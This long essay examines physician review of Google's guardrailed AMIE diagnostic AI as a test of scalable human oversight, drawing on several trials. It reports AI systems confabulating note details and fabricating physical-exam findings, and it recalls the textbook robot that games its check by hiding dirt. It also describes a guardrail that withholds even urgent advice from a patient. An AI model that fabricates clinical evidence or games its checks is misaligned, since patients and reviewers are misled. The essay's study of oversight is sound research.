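# Physician oversight of diagnostic AI as a test of scalable human oversight

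## Why medicine is a test of overseeing more capable AI

Several AI systems can now interview a patient, work out what is probably wrong and draft a treatment plan. Giving an individual patient a diagnosis or treatment plan is a regulated activity for licensed professionals, so some developers have a doctor read the draft, change it where necessary and approve it before the patient receives any advice.

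This arrangement depends on the doctor being able to tell a good draft from a bad one. That was easy to assume when the software diagnosed worse than the doctors checking it. In a growing number of controlled comparisons, the software now diagnoses better, so doctors may be approving conclusions they would not have reached alone. When the two disagree, the doctor decides, even though the AI may be more likely to be right.

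Scalable oversight is AI safety researchers' term for the general problem of how people can reliably supervise AI even when it is more capable than they are or produces more than they can check. They have studied the problem mostly through theory and laboratory exercises. Medicine is one of the few fields where this kind of supervision is already part of some people's jobs.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

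The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), where it had little to do with superhuman machines. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot. Its designers want a result that would satisfy someone who spent a few hours inspecting the room, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. They rely instead on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can satisfy by hiding the mess under a rug. The problem is how to use a limited "oversight budget". Amodei and colleagues suggest combining a few thorough checks with many quick ones, and learning when the quick ones can be trusted. In the version they propose for experiments, a learning system sees its score on only a small fraction of its attempts, perhaps 10%, while the researchers judge it on all of them.

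A doctor with a queue of AI drafts has much the same problem of limited time for checking. Interviewing the patient again would be thorough, but checking whether the note reads sensibly is faster.

By 2022 the emphasis had moved from the time oversight takes to the overseer's ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Physician review can fail for either reason. A physician may run out of time to check work he or she understands, or may have enough time and still not see the mistake.

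In 2021, before any AI was broadly better than people, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to study the ability problem. Her opening example was health advice. GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, had learned a great deal about symptoms and remedies and could plausibly have advised a sick person better than strangers on social media. But it was trained to continue text, not to give the best advice it could, and a lay person could not easily tell whether its advice was the best it could give.

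Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which the AI is more capable at some task than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The first group tries to get expert-quality work out of the AI, and the experts judge the result. Cotra gave programming, technical questions and translation as examples. Cotra later stressed that the experts must stay out of the training entirely, because the goal is to find methods that would still work if there were no experts.

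A sandwiching experiment uses a model whose ability falls between that of two groups of people. In 2021, doctors were the natural choice for the more capable group in medicine. On some tasks, primary care doctors now look more like the less capable group. The experiment still works as long as somebody can grade the answers. In the medical trials, specialists do this using scripted cases whose correct diagnosis the researchers know in advance. In a clinic, the correct diagnosis may not be known until a test result arrives weeks later, and sometimes it is never known.

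Little of the safety research has reached routine use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no literature on how human review could keep up with large volumes of AI output. Medicine can supply some of the missing experience, but only with a simple method in which one person reads a draft and decides whether to sign it.

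### How doctors already supervise other clinicians

Doctors have long been responsible for clinical work that others do. Much of it comes from nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training in diagnosis and prescribing, and from physician assistants (physician associates in Britain), who train to do many of a doctor's tasks.

In the United States, the terms of supervision depend on the state and the profession. Some states let nurse practitioners practice independently, without a doctor's signature. Others require a collaborative agreement, a written arrangement with a physician that sets out what the nurse practitioner may do and when to consult. Under direct supervision, the strictest form, the physician is nearby during the work and can step in.

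Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* that physician oversight follows no standard protocol and varies by country, role, workflow and even the individual doctor's preference. In one common model, a nurse practitioner sees patients alone while a doctor keeps ultimate responsibility, but nobody has formally defined how the doctor should supervise. Some settings require a doctor to co-sign prescriptions, diagnostic tests or specialist referrals.

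So AI developers had no precise procedure to copy. Supervision between doctors also relies on conditions that may not hold for AI. A supervising doctor has usually trained longer than the colleague they supervise, and over months of working together learns where that colleague is strong and where their work needs closer checking. A diagnostic AI may be more skilled than the doctor overseeing it, and its mistakes may not resemble a colleague's.

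Vedadi and colleagues, mainly at Google, responded with a stricter rule for their own system, guardrailed AMIE. The AI takes the history but must not give the patient individualized medical advice, meaning any diagnosis or management recommendation tailored to that patient. A licensed doctor, called the overseeing physician, reviews, edits and approves the AI's draft of that advice and is accountable for the decision. The researchers call this asynchronous oversight because the review happens after the conversation ends and before any advice goes out.

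### What the doctor has to check

When a 55-year-old man has had burning pain behind his breastbone for three weeks, the doctor or the AI begins with a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain his symptoms. His list might be acid reflux, angina (pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart) and a strained muscle, in that order. Researchers often score these lists by top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the first diagnosis is correct, and top-3 accuracy, the share in which the correct diagnosis is among the first three.

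The case then goes into a SOAP note, a standard format that the physician Lawrence Weed devised. Its four parts are:

- **Subjective:** what the patient reports. Burning pain, worse after meals.
- **Objective:** what somebody has observed or measured. Blood pressure, a heart tracing.
- **Assessment:** the clinician's interpretation. Reflux likely, angina still possible.
- **Plan:** what happens next. A drug to reduce stomach acid, a heart test, emergency care if the pain spreads to the arm.

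An AI that works by text chat cannot examine anybody, so the objective part of its note may be thin.

Now suppose the draft puts reflux first and recommends only the acid drug, while the transcript shows that the man also gets the pain when he climbs stairs, a warning sign of angina. A doctor who had taken the history in person might well have noticed that sign, but one reading a fluent, well-organized note at the end of a long clinic might sign it. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

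### Evidence that the AI may be the better diagnostician

The guardrailed version is based on AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a conversational system from Google. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared the original AMIE with 20 primary care physicians, using the format of an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). In an OSCE, a trained actor plays a patient from a script and assessors score the clinician. For example, the actor might complain of headaches and mention only if asked that she has stopped taking her blood pressure tablets.

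The study had 159 such scenarios, from providers in Canada, the United Kingdom and India. An actor went through each one twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians, also blinded, then rated the consultations. They rated AMIE better on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for the physicians, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine* whose supplement tabulates studies of this kind. The correct diagnosis was among AMIE's top three in 90% of cases and among the physicians' top three in 76%.

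The specialists found no significant difference between AMIE and the physicians on only two measures: whether the advice on escalating care was appropriate and whether the answer was free of made-up content. AMIE's lead in diagnosis did not extend to these measures, on which a supervising doctor would badly want the AI to be reliable.

Tu and colleagues also looked for the source of AMIE's advantage by having it diagnose from transcripts of the physicians' interviews. As scored by an automated grader, it was about as accurate with these as with its own interviews, and still more accurate than the physicians who had asked the questions. So AMIE was roughly as good as the doctors at gathering information and better at interpreting it. This is the paper's uncomfortable result for oversight, because a reviewing doctor mostly interprets information that somebody else has gathered.

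AMIE's successor moved from diagnosis to managing treatment across visits. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) compared it with 21 primary care physicians in 100 multi-visit scenarios. Specialists' ratings showed that AMIE's overall management reasoning was non-inferior, meaning no worse than the physicians' by more than a preset margin. AMIE scored better on the precision of its treatments and investigations and on agreement with clinical guidelines. The Decoder reports that AMIE's first-visit plan was appropriate in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for the physicians. Some of that lead may come from the design, since the researchers based the scenarios on British guidelines and built AMIE to retrieve and reason from guidelines.

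The widest gap between AI and physicians comes from Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator, which simulates a panel of clinical experts. In a 2025 preprint, it correctly diagnosed 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that the study had restricted the physicians' access to textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues, which doctors normally use for hard cases. This restriction makes the 20% a poor estimate of what doctors can do. A peer-reviewed version of the study followed in October 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that the AI's advantage there was more than twofold, compared with about fourfold in the preprint.

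Real cases are better evidence of AI's diagnostic ability than written case histories, even if they show a smaller lead over physicians. Brodeur and colleagues, in *Science* (2026), had OpenAI's o1 model give second opinions at triage, the first sorting of patients by urgency, using records from 76 real emergency department cases. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, the model was exactly or nearly right in 67.1% of cases and the physicians in 55.3%. In the study's diagnostic reasoning experiments, the scores were 97% and 74%. The two gaps aren't directly comparable because the scoring differs, but tidy case histories may well have raised the model's score.

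These trials also tested older models. The original AMIE used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and its successor used Gemini 1.5 Flash. A doctor who reviews AI drafts today is probably working with a more capable system than those in the published comparisons.

### What actors and text chat leave out

Patient actors are a respectable way to test a clinician. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* notes that medical examinations around the world use them, including Britain's PACES. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* attributes to the computer scientist Deborah Raji and colleagues a common complaint about medical AI, that exam-style benchmarks do not measure clinical ability. An OSCE partly addresses this complaint because the AI has to get the facts by talking to an actor.

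The text chat is a bigger problem, because doctors rarely take a history by typing in real time. The physicians in the 2025 AMIE study had two practice sessions and no formal training, and they had none of the information they would normally get from a patient's voice, face or physical examination. Tu and colleagues state that the study does not represent usual practice, either in person or by telemedicine. They add that AMIE's replies were much longer than the doctors', which may explain some of its high marks for empathy.

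The mix of cases was also unlike ordinary primary care, where most of the work is ruling disease out. Only ten of the 159 scenarios were designed mainly around patients with no new worrying diagnosis. AMIE seemed to keep its lead on those ten, but that is too few cases to be sure. An AI that tends to find disease would do well in a test where nearly everyone is ill, but in an ordinary practice it could send many healthy people for tests. In separate simulations, AMIE also had trouble with patients who had low English literacy.

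The comparisons make it reasonable to plan for a reviewer who is a weaker diagnostician than the AI in many cases, but they don't establish that AI is generally better than doctors or give a reason to remove the reviewer. In NOHARM, a test based on 100 real consultations between primary care and specialists, some of the 31 language models gave advice with the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Scores on medical knowledge tests only moderately predicted which models were safe.

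A doctor working with an AI may do no better than the AI alone. In a 2024 randomized trial by Goh and colleagues, also tabulated in the *Nature Medicine* comment, physicians scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning by themselves and only 76% when they could consult GPT-4, while GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. AI help did improve doctors' work in another study, reported in the supplement to the 2026 AMIE paper, where general cardiologists managed 64% of a set of complex cases better with AMIE's help and only 3% worse. The doctors in both studies were consulting an AI, not approving its finished draft. Still, the results show that composite performance, the quality of the final decision after both the AI and the reviewer have done their parts, has to be measured separately because it can't be inferred from the accuracy of either one.

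Any system in which a doctor must approve an AI's output before it reaches a patient raises four questions. Which steps does the AI take alone, and which wait for the doctor? Does the doctor see the whole conversation or only a polished summary of it? Does the doctor catch the AI's errors, and how often does he or she introduce an error into a correct draft? Who is responsible when an approved draft harms a patient?

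## Google's guardrailed AMIE: how the work is divided

In guardrailed AMIE, the AI conducts the interview and writes all the drafts, and a doctor decides what the patient is told. Vedadi and colleagues built the system on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, and split the AI's work among three agents, which are the same model given different instructions. The dialogue agent talks to the patient. The guardrail agent checks every reply for medical advice before the patient sees it. After the conversation, the note agent writes up the case and drafts a message to the patient.

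The paper prints one case in full, from the patient's first message to the reply that the doctor approved. An actor plays Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old woman with a peptic ulcer, an open sore in the lining of the stomach or upper bowel. The AI has to diagnose the ulcer by typing questions to her.

### The interview

Zhang begins by describing a burning feeling in her stomach that gets worse after meals. She also has nausea and has vomited twice in the past week. In its first phase, intake, the dialogue agent takes a standard medical history: the main complaint and how it developed, symptoms elsewhere in the body, past illnesses, medicines, family history and habits. Before each reply, it updates a running summary of what it has learned, then uses the summary and the whole conversation to choose its next question.

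Zhang says the pain comes three or four times a week, usually an hour or two after eating. She fills up quickly and has lost two or three kilograms. She has had acid reflux for about five years and occasionally takes omeprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid. She also takes ibuprofen for headaches. Her father had stomach ulcers.

Intake ends when the agent has enough information for a first differential diagnosis or reaches a turn limit. In the second phase, it revises both the differential and the summary at every turn, and looks for questions that would separate the remaining candidates. For example, the AI returns to Zhang's omeprazole, asking what dose she takes, how often, and whether it still works. It works less well than it used to, and the AI later cites this in its note as a hint that reflux may not be the whole explanation.

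The second phase ends when the agent is confident in its refined list or reaches another turn limit. So the AI decides when it has asked enough, and the doctor has to work with the information it collected.

In the last phase, the agent summarizes the conversation, asks the patient to correct the summary, invites questions and explains that a doctor will review the case. When the agent asked Zhang whether it had missed anything, she said her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which it hadn't asked about. That is a classic sign of bleeding in the stomach or upper bowel, and it was the most urgent fact in the case.

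Vedadi and colleagues also had a human clinician, either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant, interview the same character. The clinician asked Zhang directly about blood in her vomit or stools, and learned about both the coffee grounds and some black, tarry stools, another sign of bleeding. The clinician also asked for her pulse and blood pressure, which the AI did not. The AI told Zhang that the coffee grounds could be a sign of something significant, then moved on to ask whether she had any other questions. One pair of conversations isn't enough to rank the interviewers, and across the whole trial the AI covered more of the scripted warning signs than the clinicians did. But Zhang's case shows how much can depend on a patient volunteering something at the end.

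### What counts as medical advice

Near the end, Zhang asks whether this could be something serious, like cancer. The AI acknowledges that she is worried, tells her it can't discuss specific possibilities, and explains that a doctor will review the conversation and send her instructions by email.

The refusal follows from the rule against individualized medical advice, which the paper divides into diagnosis and management. A diagnosis counts as individualized advice if it rests on an interpretation of the patient's own symptoms, history or test results. Management covers treatments, medicines, lifestyle changes, tests and referrals. General information and questions do not count as individualized advice.

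The dialogue agent already has instructions not to give such advice. Vedadi and colleagues did not think that was enough, because worried patients push for answers and a model trained to be helpful may supply them. The guardrail agent therefore checks each proposed reply, using a prompt that contains the definition and examples, and rewrites the reply if it finds advice. It can make up to three attempts per turn, a limit the researchers set because the patient is waiting in a live chat.

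To build this check, the researchers had three medical students separately rate all 1,309 turns in 100 conversations from the earlier AMIE study, on a five-point scale from definitely not advice to definitely advice. Their agreement was 80%. The researchers averaged the ratings of the two students who agreed with each other most, on more than 90% of turns, and used those averages as the correct answers. They put 11 of the rated turns into the guardrail agent's prompt, six without advice and five with it. The agent classified about 96% of the remaining turns correctly.

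That figure probably overstates the guardrail's accuracy. The answer key left out the student who disagreed most, which removed some of the hard cases, and the team had used the same set of conversations to tune the prompt. Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed advice from false alarms, and for a safety check a miss is worse. Because the same model writes and checks the replies, a misunderstanding about what counts as advice could affect both steps.

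The paper's borderline examples show why the students disagreed. In one, a patient gave a blood pressure reading and the AI replied that a more detailed log would be helpful when the patient had one. This could be an ordinary request for information. It could also be a request for a test, because a doctor may well tell a patient to measure their blood pressure at home for a week to find out whether it is high.

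The second example comes from a nurse practitioner working under the same rule as the AI. A patient had received a pathology report after a miscarriage and didn't understand the term "complete mole". The nurse practitioner explained that a molar pregnancy is abnormal and never produces a viable fetus, that it can be associated with cancer, and that someone should be monitoring her pregnancy hormone level. Most of this explains a diagnosis that another clinician had already made, so it arguably follows the rule. The last part is harder to defend because it names a test this patient should be having. The evaluators did not rate either example as definitely containing advice.

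In one clear breach, a primary care physician who was also under the rule told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medicine that blood work was on its way before the overseeing physician had agreed to it. Doctors may find the rule unnatural because they learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis and are used to telling patients what they think. In *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Google's shorter account of the project, Stutz and Harris (2025) acknowledge that the workflow suits AI systems better than clinicians, who have no training in it.

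Zhang's question about cancer is easier to classify than these, and the AI clearly followed the rule. But it ranked stomach cancer fourth on the differential it wrote after the conversation, so it could reasonably have said that cancer was less likely than an ulcer but needed ruling out. Because it refused, Zhang had to wait for a doctor to approve that answer.

The rule works best against advice that names a diagnosis, investigation or treatment. On the students' scale, a turn earned the top rating only if it named one. The AI's remark that coffee-ground vomit could be significant named none of these, yet a patient could reasonably take it as bad news. A stricter guardrail might block remarks like this, but it would also make the AI sound evasive when a patient reports something frightening. Perhaps no wording of the rule avoids both problems, since three people with medical training, working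 from a detailed rubric, could not agree on where the line was.

### From conversation to note

The note agent writes the SOAP note in stages, starting with the Subjective and Objective sections, which it produces from the transcript. Constrained decoding restricts the model's output to a fixed template, so every note has fields for details such as allergies, past operations and vital signs. If the conversation doesn't cover a field, the agent enters "N/A".

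Next it writes the Assessment and the Plan, using the transcript and the two sections it has just finished. Finally, it writes the message to the patient, using the transcript and the complete note. The message has no fixed template because the researchers wanted it to sound natural and avoid jargon.

The system works in this order for two reasons. The physicians the team interviewed said they reason in much the same way, gathering the facts before interpreting them. Language models also tend to lose track of details in the middle of a long text, and a structured summary restates those details before the model draws conclusions.

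In Zhang's case the agent ranked peptic ulcer first, then gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining), inflammation of the esophagus, and stomach cancer. It proposed an urgent endoscopy (an examination of the stomach with a camera on a thin tube), an acid-reducing drug twice a day, a referral to a gastroenterologist, and changes to her diet. The draft message explained all of this in plain language, including the possibility of cancer.

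Zhang had also mentioned taking ibuprofen, one of the most common causes of peptic ulcers. The AI left it out of the summary it asked her to confirm, and she didn't notice. The draft message then advised her to avoid spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, but not ibuprofen. The plan from the nurse practitioner or physician assistant did include avoiding that family of painkillers. A doctor could have found the omission by reading the transcript, but nothing in the AI's draft would have prompted them to look for it.

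### The clinician cockpit

The overseeing physician first sees the case on a screen called the clinician cockpit. It shows the chief complaint at the top, the transcript of the conversation on the left, the four sections of the SOAP note in the middle, and the possible messages to the patient on the right. Below the messages, the physician can choose to send message A, which is the AI's draft with any changes, or message B, a standard text asking for a follow-up consultation. The physician can edit everything except the transcript and message B.

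Vedadi and colleagues designed this screen with the help of 10 outpatient physicians with 6 to more than 30 years of experience. Each joined a one-hour video call. For the first half, a researcher asked how they used patient records to make decisions. The physicians then spent 20 minutes sketching their ideal screen for supervising an AI and explained what they had drawn.

They all wanted the SOAP format, which matched their training and let them see quickly why the patient had come. They also wanted access to the full conversation, so they could see how the AI had reached its conclusions and what the patient had confirmed or denied. Finally, they wanted to be able to edit any part of the note. The finished cockpit has all three features.

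The two choices at the bottom came from the researchers' instructions for the sketching exercise, which told physicians that they would either let the AI share its plan or step in and talk to the patient themselves. So the interviews could show how physicians wanted a case presented, but they were a weaker test of what physicians would want to do about it.

In interviews after the trial, seven of the doctors who had used the cockpit said the choice was too narrow. They wanted to be able to call the patient, schedule a blood test or scan before deciding, or arrange emergency care, including an ambulance. They also asked for bullet points instead of the AI's long paragraphs in the Subjective section, and for the screen to show the care setting, such as an emergency department or a primary care clinic, because the right plan depends partly on it.

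The physicians' instructions also suggested thinking of the AI as a resident, a doctor in training, who checks in by text before finishing with a patient. A supervisor can ask a resident why they ruled something out, or send them back to ask another question, but the cockpit mostly shows physicians finished documents. Vedadi and colleagues suspect this improved accuracy, because a long exchange between doctor and AI would give the AI more chances to make things up or agree with the doctor. They also acknowledge it limited how well the two could work together.

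The doctors found editing tiring. They described rewriting the same note to suit the patient, the next clinician and whoever handles billing, all at once. Some of this effort had little to do with checking whether the AI was right. Effort that goes into shortening paragraphs leaves less for comparing the note with the transcript.

Zhang's reviewer chose to send the message and added a paragraph explaining that the plan assumed her symptoms were stable. If the vomiting came back before her appointment, and especially if she saw blood or had severe pain, she should go straight to a hospital. This was the most valuable sentence in the reply for someone who might be bleeding, and the AI had not written it. The reviewer didn't add a warning about ibuprofen or name the acid-reducing drug or its dose. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the approved plans from the human clinicians' interviews included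 the drug and dose.

### Time saved and time spent waiting

In an ordinary consultation, the doctor and patient have to be available at the same time. With asynchronous oversight, Zhang could describe her symptoms at midnight and a doctor could review the case the next morning, along with a dozen others. Some other systems have doctors supervise the AI much more closely. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat assistant from the telehealth company Alan, in which a general practitioner has to rate each of the AI's replies within 15 minutes. This reduces the harm a bad reply can do, but the service can only handle as many conversations as the doctors on duty can follow.

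Reviewing one of guardrailed AMIE's cases also took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation, so a doctor could review five cases in the time three consultations take. The saving shrinks whenever the reviewer asks for a follow-up, because the doctor then has to do both the review and the follow-up. If a follow-up takes as long as a full consultation, the saving disappears once 40% of patients need one. In the trial, about one in 15 patients needed a follow-up.

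The 40% saving may be smaller when the comparison is with a phone call or an office visit. The researchers took the consultation times from the original AMIE study, where physicians had to type to their patients, and most doctors can talk faster than they can type. The AI's long notes also reduced the saving, since reviewers spent slightly more time on its cases than on those of the human clinicians, who wrote shorter notes.

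Handling five cases in the time of three would help a busy clinic, but it is a modest form of scalable oversight. A doctor still reads every case, so twice as many patients would need twice as many hours of review. Larger savings would require shorter reviews or leaving some cases unreviewed.

Under this arrangement, the patient has to wait for advice. Zhang's conversation ended with a promise to email instructions, but she wasn't told what to do if she vomited again before they arrived. Telling her to go to a hospital would have counted as a management recommendation under the paper's definition. The guardrail therefore blocks even urgent advice unless the designers make an exception for emergencies, which I expect any real clinic would need. The patients in the trial were actors, so a delay could not harm them.

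The doctor loses the chance to ask questions. A doctor reading about coffee-ground vomit would want to know whether Zhang's stools were black, whether she felt faint when she stood up, and how much ibuprofen she was taking. The cockpit offers no quick way to find out, so the reviewer can either request a new consultation or approve a plan with gaps. Zhang's reviewer dealt with the gaps by writing instructions for what to do if she got worse. This is sensible and common in medicine, but it leaves the patient to judge whether she is bleeding. Some of the doctors interviewed afterward would always want to check certain warning signs and examination findings in person, because they considered them too important to take from the AI's account.

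### Later versions of AMIE

As of December 2026, the guardrailed AMIE paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal, although *Nature* and *Nature Medicine* have published several related papers. Google has continued to develop the technology, but its later systems have mostly dropped the strict separation between interview and advice.

AMIE was allowed to say more when it began talking to real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), it took patients' histories and also presented possible diagnoses to them. If those diagnoses were based on the patients' own symptoms, presenting them would have broken the guardrail as defined in 2025.

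Two newer systems conduct consultations by live video. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf et al., 2026) introduced AI co-clinician, in which one agent talks to the patient and another, the Clinical Planner, tracks the case and steers the questions. Like the guardrail agent, the planner supervises the talking agent, but it does so to make the consultation more thorough and does not hold back advice. In one simulated case of unstable angina, the system insisted that the patient go to an emergency room. The Decoder reports that Google DeepMind calls its intended model "triadic care", in which AI agents help patients while doctors keep clinical authority. Shah and colleagues expect such systems to need strict human review for now.

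Video would also make the reviewer's job harder. Shah and colleagues found that their system sometimes reported the results of physical examinations that never took place, apparently because the results fitted the rest of the case. A doctor working from a note and a text transcript could easily miss this. Shah and colleagues recommend that future systems label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred, and link conclusions to the evidence for them. The 2025 cockpit has no such links, so its reviewers have to search the transcript for the evidence themselves.

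The most recent version, from August 2026, uses newer Gemini 3 models and adds a third agent that watches and listens for physical signs. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested it on complete consultations with actors in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*. Its first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for primary care physicians. Its planning agent can set goals such as telling a patient to seek urgent care if their breathlessness gets worse, which guardrailed AMIE would have had to leave to the doctor.

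Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* still lists the 2025 framework for physician oversight among Google's steps toward clinical practice. It also lists a nationwide randomized study with the American healthcare provider Included Health, which was under way by August 2026. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced that study in February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* and mentioned asynchronous oversight as part of the research leading up to it. They did not specify whether a doctor would have to approve the AI's advice before patients received it.

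## The guardrailed AMIE trial: what physician review added

The trial of guardrailed AMIE used 60 scripted patients. For each patient, Vedadi and colleagues saved the draft from before the overseeing physician edited it, and had independent physicians rate both versions. This separates the quality of the AI's work from what the physician's review added, which makes the trial unusually useful for studying oversight. The AI's drafts were generally better than those of the clinicians in the comparison groups. Review tended to improve the human clinicians' diagnoses, but it made the AI's worse more often than better.

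### Three interviews for each patient

Actors played every scenario three times, once with the AI, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians worked under the same guardrail as the AI and wrote their own notes and messages for a doctor to review.

The early-career group had 20 primary care physicians with a median of 4.5 years in practice. The other, the NP/PA group, had 10 nurse practitioners with a median of 8 years and 10 physician assistants with a median of 6.

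The conditions came from the original AMIE study. British guidance expects physician assistants to diagnose or manage only half of them independently. The researchers aimed for harder-than-average conditions, since a reviewer has little to add to an easy case. An OSCE laboratory then wrote the scenarios. Each had an answer key with the probable diagnosis, plausible alternatives, the right next steps and ten "red flag" symptoms that a careful interviewer might ask about.

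Another 20 primary care physicians acted as overseers. They had a median of 12 years' experience, and all had supervised other clinicians. They didn't know whether a person or the AI had conducted the interview, though some may have guessed because the AI's notes were much longer. The researchers asked them to act as if they would be responsible for the patient's outcome. They shared 180 cases, about nine each, which gave them little practice at an unfamiliar job.

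Finally, 19 more primary care physicians rated the results against the answer key. They saw the transcript, both versions of the note and message, and the overseer's decision. Stutz and Harris acknowledge that each case received only one rating, although raters had disagreed considerably in the team's earlier studies. So a difference of two or three cases between groups may mean very little.

### How the AI's cases compared

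The AI did best on most of the main measures:

| Measure | AI | Early-career physicians | NP/PA group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that kept to the guardrail | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Red-flag symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall result good or excellent | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

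The AI and the NP/PA group followed the guardrail against individualized advice about equally well. Raters found that the AI definitely gave such advice in none of its interviews, compared with 5% of the NP/PA group's and 15% of the physicians'. Some physicians gave advice in up to four separate replies.

The red-flag scores look low for everyone, but a good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten symptoms. The laboratory wrote the lists to cover many possible lines of questioning and set no pass mark. The scores show that the AI asked more of the listed questions, but not whether 64% was enough to be safe.

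Top-1 accuracy needs more caution. An automated grader compared the first diagnosis in each note with the answer key. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model that powers guardrailed AMIE, so it might favor the AI's phrasing. However, matching a diagnosis to a known answer is fairly simple, and the human raters also thought the AI's diagnoses were the best. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the AI's list in 91.7% of scenarios.

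Vedadi and colleagues don't say which version of the note these accuracy figures describe, which is a more serious problem for anyone studying oversight. They computed accuracy before and after the overseers' edits but give only one figure per group, under the heading of composite performance. The 81.7% could therefore be the accuracy of the AI alone or of the AI and the reviewer together, depending on whether it describes the unedited or the edited notes. Evidence on what review added has to come from the human ratings.

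The saving of about 40% in physician time is also weakly supported, because no physicians in this trial handled the 60 patients from start to finish. The comparison with Tu and colleagues involves different physicians and scenarios, and the actors in that study ended each chat within 20 minutes. The time limit probably cut some consultations short, which would understate the saving, while slow typing would overstate it.

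*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) argues that any claim about time saved by AI should come with a count of the errors that remain when the work is done. The trial has a similar measure. Its raters judged the overall result poor or worse in 20% of the AI's cases, compared with 35% of the early-career physicians' and 25% of the NP/PA group's. A result was "poor" if the process contained at least one clinically significant error and the overseer failed to correct it or made the wrong decision about the message. So about 12 of the AI's 60 cases still had a serious problem after review. Tu and colleagues didn't use this scale, so we don't know whether physicians working alone, with the extra time, would have let more or fewer errors through.

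### What the edits changed

The overseers found a clinically significant reason to change half of the AI's plans and 45% of its messages to patients. They added tests, sent patients to more urgent care and cut a good deal of text.

The independent raters then judged whether the edits had made the differential diagnosis more or less appropriate. The edits improved the AI's diagnosis in 4 of 60 scenarios, made it worse in 13 and left its rating unchanged in 43. They improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and the NP/PA group's in 10, and tended to help overall for both groups.

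The raters scored the whole list of diagnoses on a five-point scale, from very inappropriate to very appropriate. An overseer could lower the score by deleting a reasonable alternative or moving it down the list, even if the right diagnosis stayed at the top. A lower rating therefore does not necessarily mean that the overseer replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

The numbers are also small. If edits were equally likely to raise or lower a rating, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. That is reasonable but not strong evidence that the edits did some harm to the AI's diagnoses, and it is much harder to read as a sign that they helped.

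The physicians' edits had more mixed effects on the rest of the plan. They generally worsened the AI's choice of tests, which was one of its strengths, but they improved its follow-up recommendations, where the NP/PA group had done better than the AI. Both results make sense if reviewers add most where the draft is weakest.

The raters also judged each overseer's final decision. In the AI's cases, they agreed with it in 50% of scenarios, thought the overseer should have asked for another consultation in 6.7%, and thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately in the remaining 43.3%. That 43.3% includes cases where the overseer should have intervened less, because the message was better left alone, and cases where the overseer should have checked more carefully, because the message needed further changes. The AI had a larger share of cases than either human group in which raters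 thought the original message should have gone out unedited.

The overseers did better with confabulations, details in a note that don't match what the patient said. Vedadi and colleagues found these in 12.5% of the AI's notes, similar to how often the human clinicians misremembered things. Most were minor, but in one case the AI missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then used its supposed absence to argue against an inflamed gallbladder. The researchers read through the edits and found that overseers consistently corrected confabulations, but they don't give a count.

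This success probably depends partly on the kind of error. A doctor can find a confabulation by comparing the note with the transcript, without being a better diagnostician than the AI. There is no such reference for deciding whether gastritis belongs above or below stomach cancer on a list. If this distinction holds more widely, physicians could remain useful checkers of an AI's facts long after its judgment surpasses theirs. They would still need to look for errors, since Zhang's reviewer had the transcript on the screen and did not restore the missing warning about ibuprofen.

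### Why the edits may not have helped

Vedadi and colleagues suggest several explanations, beginning with regression toward the mean. Strictly, this happens when someone selects cases for their extreme scores, which are partly luck and so tend to be less extreme the next time. The researchers did not select the AI's notes that way, so a related effect is more likely. Editors tend to pull any draft toward what they would have written, which improves weak drafts and damages strong ones.

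I find this explanation convincing, but it doesn't show that the review was useful. If the AI is the better diagnostician, pulling its drafts toward the doctor's level makes them worse, which is the failure people worry about when humans oversee more capable systems.

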